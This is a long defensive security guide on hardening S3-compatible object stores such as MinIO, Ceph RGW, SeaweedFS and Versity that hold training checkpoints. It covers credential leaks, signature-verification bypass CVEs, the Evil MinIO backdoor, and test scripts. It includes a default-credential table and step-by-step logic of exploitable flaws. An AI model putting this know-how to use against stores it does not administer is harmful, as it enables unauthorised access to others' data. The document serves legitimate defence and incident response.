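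Checking which setting takes precedence before restarting the server can prevent an old key from staying in use. In AIStor, the environment variables `MINIO_ROOT_USER` and `MINIO_ROOT_PASSWORD` override the configuration file, so an administrator who puts a new password in the file but leaves the old variable in place will restart the server with the old password. In SeaweedFS, a key in the configuration file replaces one from the environment. Every node in a cluster needs the new key pair, because the nodes may also use it to authenticate each other.

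Some products let an administrator disable the root account, as MinIO does with its `root_access` API setting. Disabling root also disables access keys created under it and locks everyone out if no other administrator exists, so operators should create and test another administrator account first. RustFS's list of environment variables has no equivalent. If a product has no such setting, the root credentials belong in a password vault. Garage and RGW have no S3 root account to disable, but their administration tokens and tools need the same care.

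### Testing that the old keys fail

After the restart, try the old pair from a machine that can reach the store, and then try the new one. If both fail, the cause may be the network or a certificate, and the test has shown nothing about the old key. Test each server directly as well as through the load balancer, since one of them may still have the old settings. These well-known keys are worth trying too:

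| Store | Access key ID | Secret key |
|---|---|---|
| MinIO, AIStor, SILO | `minioadmin` | `minioadmin` or `secret-CHANGE-ME` |
| RustFS | `rustfsadmin` | `rustfsadmin` |
| RustFS set up from MinIO files | `minioadmin` | `minioadmin` |
| SeaweedFS | `s3admin` | `s3secret` |
| SeaweedFS | `admin` | `secret` |
| SeaweedFS | `seaweedfsadmin` | `seaweedfsadmin` |
| Ceph RGW | `foo` | `bar` |

When a request signed with the old key fails, the error code helps identify why. `InvalidAccessKeyId` normally means that the old ID no longer exists. `SignatureDoesNotMatch` usually means that somebody changed the secret but kept the ID. `AccessDenied` is ambiguous, because a store may return it to a user whose key works but who lacks permission for that request.

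The final check is an unsigned request for the contents of a particular checkpoint bucket, which the AWS command-line tool can send with `--no-sign-request`. Requesting only the list of buckets can cause a false alarm on Ceph, where the MicroCeph tutorial shows RGW returning a normal but empty list to an anonymous user. If SeaweedFS returns the bucket's contents, either the whole store is still in Allow-All Mode or someone has made that bucket public.

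## Closing MinIO's 2023 credential leak and checking whether it was used

Until March 2023, a MinIO cluster would send its root credential to anyone who could connect to it and knew which request to make. Upgrading closes this flaw, CVE-2023-28432, but anyone who copied the credential before the upgrade can still use it afterwards. An organisation that ever ran an affected release therefore also needs to find out whether anyone did.

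### How clusters leaked the root password

All the servers in a MinIO cluster need the same settings. MinIO's AIStor guide *Enable FIPS Mode* tells administrators to copy the environment file to every node and make sure the copies are identical. The guide's example file contains the root user and password.

A MinIO server also checked for differences itself when it started, by requesting its peers' settings and comparing them with its own. The source code in Mr-xn's *CVE-2023-28432 nuclei templates* shows that a server made these requests only during startup. Its peers would answer them at any time, though, and in the affected releases they didn't check who sent them.

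NVD's *CVE-2023-28432 Detail* (2023) says that MinIO returned "all environment variables", which is slightly too broad. In *MinIO CVE-2023-28432 & 自更新 RCE 分析*, the pseudonymous researcher exp10it quotes the function that collected them, which read only variables whose names begin with `MINIO_` and skipped some that may differ between nodes. The reply included the root user and password, but not an Amazon key stored in `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`.

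The flaw doesn't affect a server running alone, because such a server has no peers to compare settings with. But a cluster can run on one machine. The test cluster in SentinelOne's *CVE-2023-28432* started with one Docker Compose command, and a researcher's workstation could run an affected cluster the same way.

The first affected release is `RELEASE.2019-12-17T23-16-33Z` and the first fixed one is `RELEASE.2023-03-20T20-16-18Z`, so MinIO shipped the flaw for more than three years. HKCERT wrongly dates the fix to 3 March 2023, and an administrator who relied on that date would treat the vulnerable 13 March release as safe.

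Products that bundle an old MinIO for its permissive licence need particular attention. MinIO's *Security Vulnerabilities in Older Code* dates the last Apache-licensed release to 22 April 2021. That release is well inside the affected range, and MinIO did not backport the 2023 fixes to it.

MinIO's *RELEASE.2023-03-20T20-16-18Z* (2023) lists the change that closed the leak. A server must now present a valid internode token before its peers answer. As exp10it notes, the peers also send hashes of their settings, which are enough to detect a difference but don't contain the password.

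### The second flaw

The same release fixed CVE-2023-28434, which let a user with broad permissions write to the reserved buckets where MinIO keeps its own records, including users and policies. MinIO normally rejects client requests to these buckets. The advisory's text, in Ecosyste.ms' *Privilege Escalation on Linux/MacOS*, includes the code for that check. The check exempted several kinds of request, such as those from the web console, and identified them by what they looked like. An attacker could disguise a form upload as an exempt request and put an object into any bucket.

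The attacker needed working credentials with permission on every bucket (`arn:aws:s3:::*`), and the server had to have console access enabled. A training job's key limited to one bucket would not have been enough. Unlike the leak, this flaw also affected servers outside clusters.

Setting `MINIO_BROWSER=off` blocks the attack, which requires the console. The advisory's badly worded workaround instead tells administrators to enable browser access and turn off `MINIO_BROWSER=off`, which would leave the console on. *DIVD-2023-00037* (van der Horst, 2023), a notice for the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), repeats the confusing wording, so an administrator may have followed the instructions and stayed vulnerable.

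### The Evil MinIO intrusion

Security Joes, an incident response company, describes the best-documented attack in *New Attack Vector In The Cloud* (2023), which Wiz's *Evil_MinIO campaign* (2023) dates to 4 September 2023. According to Security Joes, the attackers persuaded an engineer at the victim company to "update" MinIO to a vulnerable release. The report doesn't explain how. The server ran on a rented Amazon virtual machine, and the engineer had started it with full operating system privileges.

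The attackers then used the leak to get the root credential in a single request, which let them log in with MinIO's ordinary command-line client, `mc`. An administrator can use that client to update a whole cluster and choose where the servers download the new version from. The attackers pointed the servers to a modified copy of MinIO, which the cluster installed.

According to exp10it, affected MinIO releases checked the signature on a new version only if their environment contained a public key. Without one, they still compared the file with a SHA-256 hash, but this gave no protection because the attackers supplied both. MinIO's official Docker images did set the key, so attackers could not push a modified server to them in this way. Since the March 2023 release, MinIO has checked every update against its official key.

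The modified server stored and served objects as usual, but it also ran any command sent in a URL parameter called `alive`, without requiring a login. Its source code was on GitHub as `evil_minio`, with a step-by-step guide. Security Joes found no link between its author and the attackers. The backdoor was inside the MinIO program, so there were no suspicious extra files. A month after someone first submitted the program to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, none of them flagged it.

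Security Joes' automated monitoring detected the attack when MinIO began running Bash commands and trying to download Python scripts, neither of which an object store needs to do. The monitoring blocked the commands and alerted the company's investigators. The attackers' scripts would have sent details of the machine to a control server, which determined whether the machine was worth more effort. The scripts would then have scanned the surrounding network. A checkpoint server is a good place to start such a scan because training nodes connect to it.

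It is unclear what the second flaw, CVE-2023-28434, contributed. Security Joes says the attackers exploited both flaws, but the four steps it lists need only the leak, and exp10it also used the leaked password to run code without the second flaw. The root credential already has more permissions than that flaw requires. Turning off the console would therefore not have stopped this attack.

### How the accounts differ

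MinIO's *Understanding the Attack Vector for CVE-2023-28432 and CVE-2023-28434* describes an attack on "publicly available MinIO object storage clusters" and doesn't mention the engineer. Security Joes had seen only one incident. Dark Reading's *MinIO Cyberattack Showcases Fresh Corporate Cloud Vector* (2023) gives another version, in which the engineer installed the backdoored server directly.

If the attackers found an old cluster on the internet, an upgrade or a firewall would have stopped them. But if they talked an engineer into installing a vulnerable release, the same trick could work against a fully patched store, so the organisation also needs a rule about who may change the version and where they may download it from.

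Security Joes' account deserves the most weight because the company examined the server and MinIO refers readers to its analysis. The two accounts may be compatible, since Security Joes classifies the attackers' way in as a public-facing application. The attackers may therefore have needed both the engineer's mistake and a reachable port.

### From the fix to the latest attempts

Attackers were exploiting the leak within a week of the fix. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, reported seeing these attacks, and the official record, the CVE Program's *Minio Information Disclosure in Cluster Deployment* (2023), linked to its report by 27 March 2023. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the leak to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) a few weeks later. GCVE (2023), a public vulnerability database, combines the KEV dates with newer data from decoy servers.

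| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | MinIO releases the fix for both flaws | MinIO |
| 21 March 2023 | MinIO discloses both flaws (the official records are dated 22 March) | MinIO |
| 21 April 2023 | CISA adds the leak to KEV and sets a deadline of 12 May | GCVE |
| 4 September 2023 | Security Joes reports the intrusion | Wiz |
| 19 September 2023 | CISA adds CVE-2023-28434 and sets a deadline of 10 October | GCVE |
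| 22 October 2026 | Latest recorded attempt to exploit the leak | GCVE |

In December 2023, GreyNoise's *The Seventh Day Of Tagsmas (2023)* still reported regular probes for vulnerable servers. Since 11 March 2024, attackers haven't needed to write any code, because *MinIO Bootstrap Verify Information Disclosure* (joel and RicterZ, 2024) provides a ready-made module for Metasploit, a widely used attack-testing tool.

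The Shadowserver Foundation, which runs decoy servers, recorded the October 2026 attempt. It logged one connection that day and an average of two a day over the previous 90 days. These were few, and they were attempts on decoys, not break-ins, but somebody is still trying a flaw that MinIO fixed three and a half years ago.

CVSS, the usual severity score, is a poor guide to which flaw to check first. It rates the leak 7.5 out of 10 and CVE-2023-28434 8.8. The leak's score is lower because it covers only the information revealed, not what an attacker can do with a root password. EPSS estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. On 26 October 2026, it gave 84% for the leak and 8% for CVE-2023-28434. These figures cover attacks anywhere in the world, so they don't measure the risk to a particular organisation's store.

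### OpenAI's sample code

GreyNoise's report on the exploitation was mainly about OpenAI. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023, its sample code for developers used a MinIO Docker image from March 2022, which is an affected release. GreyNoise opened an issue on the project's GitHub page. GreyNoise had no information that anyone was targeting servers built from the sample, but it pointed out that attackers who scan in bulk for a flaw will try every server they find.

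GreyNoise didn't say whether the sample started a cluster or a single server, and a single server would not have leaked anything. So the finding is better evidence of how old images spread than of danger to OpenAI's users.

### Which releases the store has run

The first step in checking an existing store is to find out which releases it has run. `mc admin info` shows only the current release. Earlier release names may still appear in the Git history of Compose and Helm files, package manager logs, old server logs and backups of the host.

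A review should record when each affected release was in use and whether MinIO ran as a cluster at the time. Any move to an older release needs an explanation, and the engineer who made the change may remember who suggested it. If the records are missing, the safest assumption is that a cluster set up before 20 March 2023 was affected.

An outside scan can't fill the gaps, because even a perfect one would only show what is running today. DIVD's volunteers began scanning for CVE-2023-28434 on 26 September 2023 and stopped on 30 November because they couldn't find a good way to recognise vulnerable servers remotely.

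### Who asked for the settings

SentinelOne suggests searching logs for requests to the leaking endpoint. Its path starts with `/minio/bootstrap/`, so this command finds them in a web server's or proxy's access logs, including compressed ones:

```
zgrep -F '/minio/bootstrap/' access.log*
```

The cluster's own servers made these requests legitimately, mostly around restarts. They normally connect to each other directly, so their requests should not appear in a proxy's log. If a server running an affected release answered a request from any other address with status 200, it is safest to assume that the sender has the root password.

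MinIO's own audit log may not show these requests, because in the code that Mr-xn quotes, the function that answers them doesn't write an audit entry. A proxy's log won't include clients that connected directly to port 9000. Network flow records can show who connected to that port, but not what they requested.

Few organisations will have complete logs going back to 2019, and an empty search proves little if the logs cover only the last 90 days. Keeping the store on a private network doesn't rule out a leak either, because anyone who had an account on a training node that could reach the store, including people who have since left, could have read the root password. Without complete logs, it is sensible to treat the password as stolen, since replacing it is far less disruptive than leaving a stolen password in use.

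### Whether the server program is genuine

The next check is whether the MinIO program is the one its publisher released. On Linux, these commands print the SHA-256 hash of the installed file and of the program actually running, which can differ if someone has replaced the file since the last restart:

```
sha256sum "$(command -v minio)"
sudo sha256sum /proc/$(pidof -s minio)/exe
```

The results should match the publisher's hash for that exact release, fetched from the publisher on a different machine. Comparing the nodes with each other is not enough, because exp10it's test update replaced the program on every node in the cluster, so all the copies would match. The server's own version number is also weak evidence, since whoever modifies the program can choose it.

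MinIO also signed its releases with minisign. A valid signature is better evidence than a matching hash, provided the public key comes from a trusted source. If the organisation built the program itself, there is no published hash, so it has to compare the program's hash with the build system's record.

The hash of the modified server that Security Joes found is:

```
42aaacf6871108a45e1ae8ede15bc7cdcb9cf9ede067059524ba8d3b8928e91c
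```

A matching hash is conclusive evidence of the backdoor, but recompiling the backdoor changes its hash, so a mismatch is very weak evidence that it is absent. Security Joes also published a YARA rule (a pattern that scanning tools search for in files) that may detect close variants of the backdoor.

When MinIO runs in a container, a pushed update changes the running container, not the image it started from. `docker diff` lists files changed since the container was created. Recreating the container or doing a normal upgrade removes the modified program, so a clean program today doesn't show that the old one was clean. Any surviving backups and disk snapshots from the affected period are worth hashing.

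### Updates and users nobody ordered

An intruder with the root credential may have left the server program alone and simply created a user. These commands list the store's users, the extra access keys belonging to one of them, and the policies (`STORE` is the name that `mc` uses for the server):

```
mc admin user list STORE
mc admin user svcacct list STORE trainer
mc admin policy list STORE
```

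The second command should be run for every user, including root, and any key whose purpose nobody can explain should be disabled. Attackers may choose ordinary-looking names. In the Security Joes case, Windows scripts on the attackers' control server created administrator accounts called `support` and `servicemanager`.

Comparing the server's restarts with the organisation's maintenance records can reveal unexpected updates. A pushed update restarts the whole cluster, and exp10it found that MinIO accepted one only if the date in its release name was later than the running version's. An intrusion of this kind can therefore look like a routine upgrade that nobody remembers doing.

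In the host's process records, any shell that MinIO started, such as `bash` or `sh`, also needs investigating, as does any `curl` or `wget` download by the account that runs MinIO. Searching access logs for the `alive` parameter would find use of the published backdoor but would miss exp10it's test version, which took its commands from a request header that web servers don't usually log.

If any of these checks finds a modified server or commands that nobody can explain, the host itself is compromised and replacing MinIO is not enough. The machine needs rebuilding after someone has copied its disk for investigation.

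### Every other secret in the environment

The root password was not necessarily the only secret in the reply. This command lists the names of the `MINIO_` variables that the server started with, without printing their values:

```
sudo cat /proc/$(pidof -s minio)/environ | tr '\0' '\n' \
  | grep '^MINIO_' | cut -d= -f1
```

It doesn't show settings that MinIO read from a file after it started, so any file named in `MINIO_CONFIG_ENV_FILE` needs checking as well. The relevant values are those in the environment while the affected release was running, which may differ from today's. The list may include passwords for the company's login system, or for databases and message queues that MinIO notifies when objects change. Each password needs replacing at the service that accepts it and anywhere else it was reused.

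The encryption key in `MINIO_KMS_SECRET_KEY` needs more care because MinIO uses it as a static key for encrypting stored objects. Someone who has it and a copy of the drives or a backup may be able to decrypt the checkpoints without going through the server. But an administrator who deletes the old key before re-encrypting existing objects could make the organisation's checkpoints unreadable.

Some variables contain only the path to a secret. The private key for KES, MinIO's key-management server, is normally in a file, so the leak revealed the key's location but not the key. An attacker who could then read files from the host could still get the key.

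On many of the affected releases, an attacker with the root password didn't need to install a backdoor to read files from the machine or container that MinIO ran on. According to MinIO's notice, releases from 24 July 2020 until the fix on 29 July 2022 had another flaw that let anyone with permission to update the server read those files. The root credential includes that permission. If a cluster ran a release with this flaw, the list of secrets to replace should therefore include those in any file the MinIO process could read.

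### Why upgrading leaves the attacker's access intact

Upgrading MinIO replaces the program but not the environment file, so the new server starts with the same root password. That password doesn't expire, and requests signed with it still pass the signature check. Any users and access keys the attacker created also survive, because MinIO stores them with its data.

An organisation that installed the fix on release day could therefore still be exposed to an attacker who had read the password the day before. A vulnerability scanner that checks version numbers would not flag the server, and the attacker's logins would look like an administrator's.

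Rotating the password without upgrading also fails, because an affected cluster exposes the new password as readily as the old one. The upgrade has to come first, also because the March 2023 release fixes root credential rotation itself, according to its notes. That release is the minimum for closing these two flaws, but it lacks all later fixes, so the upgrade should go straight to a version that still gets patches.

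If there is any doubt about whether the running MinIO program has been modified, stopping it and replacing its file or container with the new version is safer than using the built-in update command. That command relies on the old program to replace itself, and a modified server could report success while changing nothing.

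## Checking that the store verifies request signatures

A strong secret key protects a store only if the server rejects requests signed with the wrong key. MinIO servers have repeatedly failed to do this. They looked up the user named in an upload, confirmed that this user had permission to write, and saved the file without checking that the sender had the user's secret key.

### Why each upload format needs its own check

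S3 clients can send a file in several ways. A client that hashes a 980 GB checkpoint before uploading it has to read the whole file twice, so Amazon also lets clients send data in chunks as they read it. They can then add a checksum at the end, in a trailer. The client names its choice in the `x-amz-content-sha256` header:

| Value of the header | What protects the data |
|---|---|
| A SHA-256 hash | The request's signature, which covers the hash |
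| `UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD` | Nothing in SigV4 |
| `STREAMING-AWS4-HMAC-SHA256-PAYLOAD` | A signature on each chunk |
| `STREAMING-AWS4-HMAC-SHA256-PAYLOAD-TRAILER` | A signature on each chunk and on the trailer |
| `STREAMING-UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD-TRAILER` | A checksum in the trailer, which only catches accidental damage |

"Unsigned" refers only to the data. In all five formats the client still signs the request itself, and the server has to check that signature to know who is uploading.

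A signature can arrive in the Authorization header, a presigned URL or a web form field. MinIO also has separate functions for receiving a whole object, one part of a large object, and an archive that the server unpacks. The server has to check the signature in every combination it accepts, so a developer who adds a format has to find all the places that need a check.

Developers add formats to keep up with changes in client software. Benjamin (2024) reported in *uploads with java and golang SDKs can fail when checksum is requested* that RGW lacked support for two of the streaming formats. A 2025 Red Hat bug report described a similar problem with boto3, Amazon's Python library. OpenStack's image service could no longer upload to RGW after boto3 version 1.36 began adding checksums by default.

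### The bypasses of 2020 and 2025

In April 2020 MinIO fixed CVE-2020-11012, a flaw in its administration interface that let anyone who knew an administrator's access key ID perform administrative operations without the secret key. CIRCL's *ghsa-xv4r-vccv-mg4w* (2021) gives the example of creating service accounts, which are extra access keys for an existing user. An attacker could therefore use the ID to get a complete key pair, and upgrading the server would not by itself have revoked that pair.

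MinIO found this flaw in an internal audit and fixed it in `RELEASE.2020-04-23T00-58-49Z`. It had seen no attacks. The advisory doesn't explain the faulty code, but NVD's *CVE-2020-11012* (2020) classes the flaw as "Improper Handling of Exceptional Conditions". This may mean that the check correctly rejected the request but the server processed it anyway.

The next bypass, CVE-2025-31489, affected uploads in the unsigned-trailer format. The server ignored their signatures, so a client could sign with any secret. An attacker needed an access key ID with write permission and the name of a bucket that key could write to. MinIO's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-31489* (2025), calls such uploads "trivial and easy via curl".

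Wiz's *CVE-2025-31489* lists `RELEASE.2023-05-18T00-05-36Z` as affected, and OpenCVE's *MinIO performs incomplete signature validation for unsigned-trailer uploads* (2025) lists `RELEASE.2025-04-03T14-56-28Z` as the fix. Servers therefore accepted forged unsigned-trailer uploads for nearly two years. In its AIStor release notes, MinIO (2025) promised to "enforce signature validation on all object uploads". A year later, Arvin Shivram of Brutecat Security found two kinds of upload that still bypassed this validation.

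### The two flaws of April 2026

The first, CVE-2026-41145, arose because two parts of the server looked for the user's credentials in different places. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-41145* includes the relevant line of code. For an upload in the unsigned-trailer format, the server's steps amounted to this:

```
read the access key ID from the Authorization header
    or from the query string
stop unless that user may write to this bucket
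if the request has an Authorization header:
    stop unless the signature is correct
save the object
```

The first step accepted an ID from either the Authorization header or the query string, but the server checked the signature only if the header existed. If a client put its credentials in the query string, the server found that the user had permission and skipped the signature check. The flaw affected the functions for whole objects and for parts of large ones.

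The second flaw, CVE-2026-40344, was in the function that unpacks archives. MinIO calls this feature Snowball auto-extract, and it lets a client upload many small files in a single tar file. The function chose its signature check from a list of formats:

```
stop unless the named user may write to this bucket
depending on the upload format:
    signed:            stop unless the signature is correct
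    signed in chunks:  stop unless the signature is correct
    (no entry for the unsigned-trailer format)
unpack the archive and save its files
```

When MinIO's developers added the unsigned-trailer format, they updated the functions for ordinary uploads but not this one. It had no entry for the new format, so the server skipped the signature check and went straight to the last step. A single forged request could therefore place many files in a bucket.

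In both cases, the access key ID of a user with write access to the bucket was enough. The server checked that user's permissions but did not verify that the user had sent the request.

The permission check limited the attacker to buckets that the borrowed ID could write to, although the advisory's summary says "any bucket". A training job's ID might have write access to only one checkpoint bucket, which is enough to replace a checkpoint. The root user's ID gave the attacker write access to every bucket.

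Access key IDs are easy to obtain because every presigned URL contains its signer's ID, which stays readable after a download link expires. If the signer also had write permission, everyone who received such a link, or read a log containing it, had the ID needed to upload to the store.

Docker Scout lists an EPSS estimate of a 0.13% chance that someone will exploit CVE-2026-41145 within 30 days, compared with 84% for MinIO's 2023 credential leak. The gap is plausible because someone scanning the internet doesn't know a random store's IDs. But the low estimate is a poor guide to the risk from former colleagues and contractors, who may know them.

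### Whether the 2026 flaws repeat the 2025 mistake

The two 2026 flaws are largely gaps that the 2025 fix left open. MinIO's advisory, which OSV reproduces, traces both to the change that added the unsigned-trailer format in May 2023. The 2025 flaw dates back to the same release.

Before April 2025, the server accepted an incorrect signature in the Authorization header. The code that Shivram examined rejected one there, so the 2025 fix most likely added the condition "if the request has an Authorization header". The fix made the server check signatures in the header but not in the query string. The archive function didn't check signatures for this format before or after the fix.

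The archive flaw therefore repeats the 2025 mistake in a function that nobody had corrected. The query-string flaw has the same effect, but in that case the signature check existed and the server could skip it. Both flaws would have been harmless if the server had refused every request that had not passed a signature check, except those it deliberately treated as anonymous.

The April release of SILO, the community fork, is stricter. According to Pigsty's *Release Note* (2026), which covers the fork under its earlier name, the server now rejects all unsigned-trailer uploads that use presigned query parameters. The archive function also now checks signatures on unsigned-trailer uploads.

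The fork lists the two fixes separately, as GHSA-hv4r-mvr4-25vw for the query-string flaw and GHSA-9c4q-hq6p-c237 for the archive flaw. The flaws also have separate CVE records, and OSV's *BIT-minio-2026-40344* (2026) covers only the archive function. A supplier of rebuilt MinIO packages could truthfully report fixing one flaw while the other remained, so an administrator should ask about both.

### Extra headers on Ceph upload links

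Ceph's RGW had a subtler problem. It checked signatures, and calculated them correctly, but then obeyed instructions that the signature didn't cover.

Ceph's RGW verified the headers that a request listed as signed, but it also applied `x-amz-` headers that were not on the list, as McTaggart (2026) explains in the announcement of Ceph's August security fixes. Amazon requires clients to sign every `x-amz-` header and rejects requests with unsigned ones. AWS's *CVE-2026-54330* (2026) describes RGW's behaviour as a departure from the S3 specification.

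The flaw matters most for presigned URLs, because one person signs the link and another person sends the request. Suppose a lab gives a contractor a link for uploading one fine-tuned checkpoint. The lab has decided some things by signing the link and left others at their defaults:

| What the lab intended | Could the contractor change it on an affected RGW? |
|---|---|
| An upload to this bucket, under this name | No, the signature covers the method and path |
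| A link that expires tomorrow | No, the signature covers the lifetime |
| A particular checkpoint | Yes, and on Amazon too, because upload links don't sign the body |
| An access setting that the lab signed | No, the signature covers its value |
| Settings that the lab left at their defaults | Yes, by adding `x-amz-` headers |

ZeroServices, the hosting company whose upgrade caused failed requests, gives the example of a header that makes the new object publicly readable. That header alone exposes only a file the contractor already has, though it also lets them distribute the file from the lab's server. McTaggart still rates the possible harm to confidentiality and integrity as high, because RGW obeyed any `x-amz-` header.

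A signer can lock a setting by including it when creating the link. In Red Hat's *CORS ACL's prevents access to buckets with presigned PUT URI's*, a user asks for the object to be private, and the resulting link lists `x-amz-acl` among its signed headers. Anyone using the link must then send that header with the signed value. This protects only the settings the signer includes. Signing upload links with a separate user who can only upload to one bucket also helps.

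Ceph 19.2.6 and 20.2.4 fix the flaw by rejecting requests with an unsigned `host` or `x-amz-` header (Donnelly, 2026, *Squid v19.2.6 and Tentacle v20.2.4 released*). Ceph's own client for synchronising sites had been sending such requests, so deployments with several sites need a temporary setting during the upgrade. Debian's *CVE-2026-54330* lists the Ceph packages in Debian 12 and 13 as still vulnerable and only the development versions as fixed.

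The first version of the fix was too strict and also rejected uploads with an unsigned `Content-Type` header, which tells browsers what kind of file an object is and grants no permissions. Amazon's PHP library began signing that header only in version 3.385.3, so older versions stopped working. ZeroServices learned of the problem from a customer who was losing roughly one upload in three. The gateway's log listed no user or bucket because the request failed before RGW linked it to an account.

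The company found the cause by capturing the traffic and replaying an identical request against the old and new releases. The old release, kept on one idle gateway, accepted the request, but the new one refused it until the client signed `Content-Type`.

ZeroServices then turned on `rgw_sigv4_insecure`, an option that restores the old header check. Uploads recovered at once, and the three other security fixes stayed in place. But the option reopens CVE-2026-54330, so anyone who uses it should know which upload links are in circulation and set a date for turning it off.

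Ceph's *Squid* (2026) records a better fix in 19.2.7, released on 12 October 2026. This version no longer always requires a signed `Content-Type`. It also no longer requires clients to list `x-amz-content-sha256` among the signed headers, which is safe because the signature covers that value anyway. Users of the newer release line were still waiting for the fix in late October, when Ceph's *Tentacle* (2026) listed 20.2.4 as the latest version.

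### MinIO headers meant for replication

In March 2026 MinIO disclosed another flaw in how it handled headers, GHSA-3rh2-v3gr-35p9 (CVE-2026-34204). Verifying signatures did not protect against it, because the attacker was a legitimate user who could sign any request.

MinIO can replicate a bucket by copying its objects to another MinIO installation. If an object is encrypted, the sending server must also pass on the information needed to decrypt it, which it puts in headers that begin with `X-Minio-Replication-`. The receiving server saves the contents of these headers as internal encryption metadata. A separate header marks the request as replication traffic.

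According to OSV's *GHSA-3rh2-v3gr-35p9* (2026), the server converted the encryption headers into internal metadata without confirming that the request was part of a replication. It also didn't check for the replication permission, because it treated the request as an ordinary upload. Any user with permission to upload could therefore attach encryption metadata with keys that didn't exist.

The upload succeeded, but every later request for the object failed because the server tried to decrypt it. According to the advisory, such an object is "permanently unreadable through the S3 API". The data on the drives may still be intact, since the server never encrypted it with the false keys, but someone would have to recover it without using the S3 API.

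An attacker who can upload files can usually destroy a checkpoint anyway by overwriting it, so the flaw adds less risk than its severity score of 7.1 suggests. Its main advantage for an attacker is that the damaged checkpoint stays in the bucket, so the training team may not discover the problem until a crashed job tries to resume. If the bucket keeps old versions, a checkpoint uploaded before the attack should still be available.

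The first affected release is `RELEASE.2024-03-30T09-41-56Z`. MinIO fixed the flaw in AIStor on 26 March 2026 but not in the open-source server, and SILO fixed it on 17 April.

### Secret keys leaking through Versity's user lookup

To check a signature, the server must first look up the secret key that belongs to the access key ID, so it processes the ID before it knows whether the sender is genuine. The Versity Gateway had a flaw in this step, disclosed on 7 December 2026 as CVE-2026-64854.

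The gateway can keep its users in an LDAP directory, a central user database of the kind many universities and companies run. To find a user, it sends the directory a search expression containing the access key ID. Versions before 1.7.0 had an injection flaw, in which characters in the ID that have a special meaning in search expressions could change the search.

OffSeq's *Versity Gateway* (2026) reports that an attacker without any credentials could use it for "blind extraction of user secret keys". In a blind attack, the server never returns the secret, so the attacker sends many requests that each test a yes-or-no guess about it and infers the answers from how the server responds. If each request tests one guess at one character, a 40-character secret drawn from 64 possible characters takes at most 2,560 requests, a very small load for a server built to handle training traffic. The attacker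 ends up with working keys because SigV4 requires the directory to hold usable secrets rather than hashes.

The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10, and OffSeq knew of no attacks when it published its page. It affects only gateways that keep their users in LDAP. Those gateways need version 1.7.0 and, if untrusted people could reach them, new secret keys for every user in the directory after the upgrade. A stolen secret key produces valid signatures, so no signature test will reveal the theft. Access logs might reveal it if they contain many failed requests whose access key IDs include parentheses or asterisks.

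### Blocking a format at a proxy

MinIO offers a workaround for the two flaws of April 2026 to anyone who can't upgrade immediately. A reverse proxy, which receives clients' requests and passes them to the store, can reject every request whose `x-amz-content-sha256` header is `STREAMING-UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD-TRAILER`. This blocks attacks that use either flaw, because both depend on the request format that value indicates.

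MinIO has recommended this kind of measure before. The workaround in a 2021 advisory, listed by GitLab, was to block web-form uploads at a proxy.

The rule works only if every request passes through the proxy. Clients that can connect directly to port 9000 can bypass it, so the firewall has to admit only the proxy and the other MinIO servers, which use the same port to communicate with each other. The proxy also has to decrypt HTTPS to read the header. It should forward the `Host` header unchanged, because clients sign it and a different value would make legitimate requests fail.

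The greater difficulty is that ordinary clients use this format. Recent versions of boto3 send it by default for uploads over HTTPS, so a training script could fail at its next checkpoint as soon as the rule takes effect. MinIO suggests that clients switch to the variant with signed chunks, but not every client library offers it. With boto3 it is simpler to turn off the default checksums by setting this environment variable for the job:

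```
AWS_REQUEST_CHECKSUM_CALCULATION=when_required
```

It is best to make this change first and block the format only after it disappears from the proxy's logs. In the meantime, the store loses an end-to-end check for accidental damage, so it makes sense to keep a separate hash of each checkpoint.

MinIO also suggests limiting write permission to trusted users. This reduces the number of IDs an attacker could use, but training jobs need write permission, and their IDs matter most for checkpoints.

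The March flaw needs its own rule, which rejects requests containing `X-Minio-Replication-Server-Side-Encryption-` headers unless they also contain the header that marks replication traffic. A store that doesn't use replication can reject any client request containing these headers.

Blocking requests is safer than having the proxy rewrite them. ZeroServices considered removing the unsigned `Content-Type` header at its proxy, which would have made the failed uploads work. But RGW would then have stored the customer's images, which the customer served to browsers straight from the bucket, as generic binary files.

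A proxy rule is a reasonable stopgap for the days it takes to arrange an upgrade. It is a poor long-term fix for the last open-source MinIO release, because that release has other unfixed flaws that don't depend on this format.

### Testing a store

Tests like these are best run on an empty bucket, here called `sigtest`, with a user whose only permission is to write to that bucket. If the user lacked write permission, the server might reject a forged request for that reason, and the test would not show whether the server checks signatures.

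The first step is to find out which formats the organisation's clients send. With Amazon's command-line tool, this command uploads a small file and shows the format:

```
aws s3api put-object --endpoint-url https://store.example:9000 \
  --bucket sigtest --key control --body small.bin --debug 2>&1 \
  | grep -io 'x-amz-content-sha256[^,]*'
```

Other programs that write to the store, such as the training framework, backup tools and `rclone`, may use different formats. Amazon's Python library can use a different format over plain HTTP than over HTTPS, so the test should use the same protocol as the real jobs.

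The **wrong-secret test** repeats each program's upload with the correct access key ID and an incorrect secret key. The server should answer with status 403, usually with the error `SignatureDoesNotMatch`. Listing the bucket afterwards with the correct secret key shows whether a new object appeared. Running the same program with and without the checksum setting above tests two formats.

Large checkpoints need an extra test because clients upload them in parts. A client with a wrong secret normally fails when it asks to begin the upload, so it never reaches the function that receives the parts. This Python code begins the upload with the correct secret and sends a part with the wrong one:

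```
import boto3
from botocore.config import Config

def client(secret):
    return boto3.client("s3",
        endpoint_url="https://store.example:9000",
        region_name="us-east-1",
        aws_access_key_id="TEST-ID",
        aws_secret_access_key=secret,
        config=Config(signature_version="s3v4"))

good, bad = client("TEST-SECRET"), client("wrong")
target = {"Bucket": "sigtest", "Key": "part-test"}
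upload = good.create_multipart_upload(**target)

# This line must end in an error:
bad.upload_part(**target, UploadId=upload["UploadId"],
                PartNumber=1, Body=b"test")
```

**An unsigned extra header and an expired link.** One upload link is enough for both tests. In a Python session where `good` is defined as above, this creates a link that lasts one minute:

```
print(good.generate_presigned_url("put_object",
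    Params={"Bucket": "sigtest", "Key": "link-test"},
    ExpiresIn=60))
```

With the link in the shell variable `LINK`, the following commands try it normally, then with a harmless extra header, and then after it has expired:

```
curl -i -T small.bin "$LINK"                          # expect 200
curl -i -T small.bin -H 'x-amz-meta-test: 1' "$LINK"  # expect 403
sleep 61
curl -i -T small.bin "$LINK"                          # expect 403
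```

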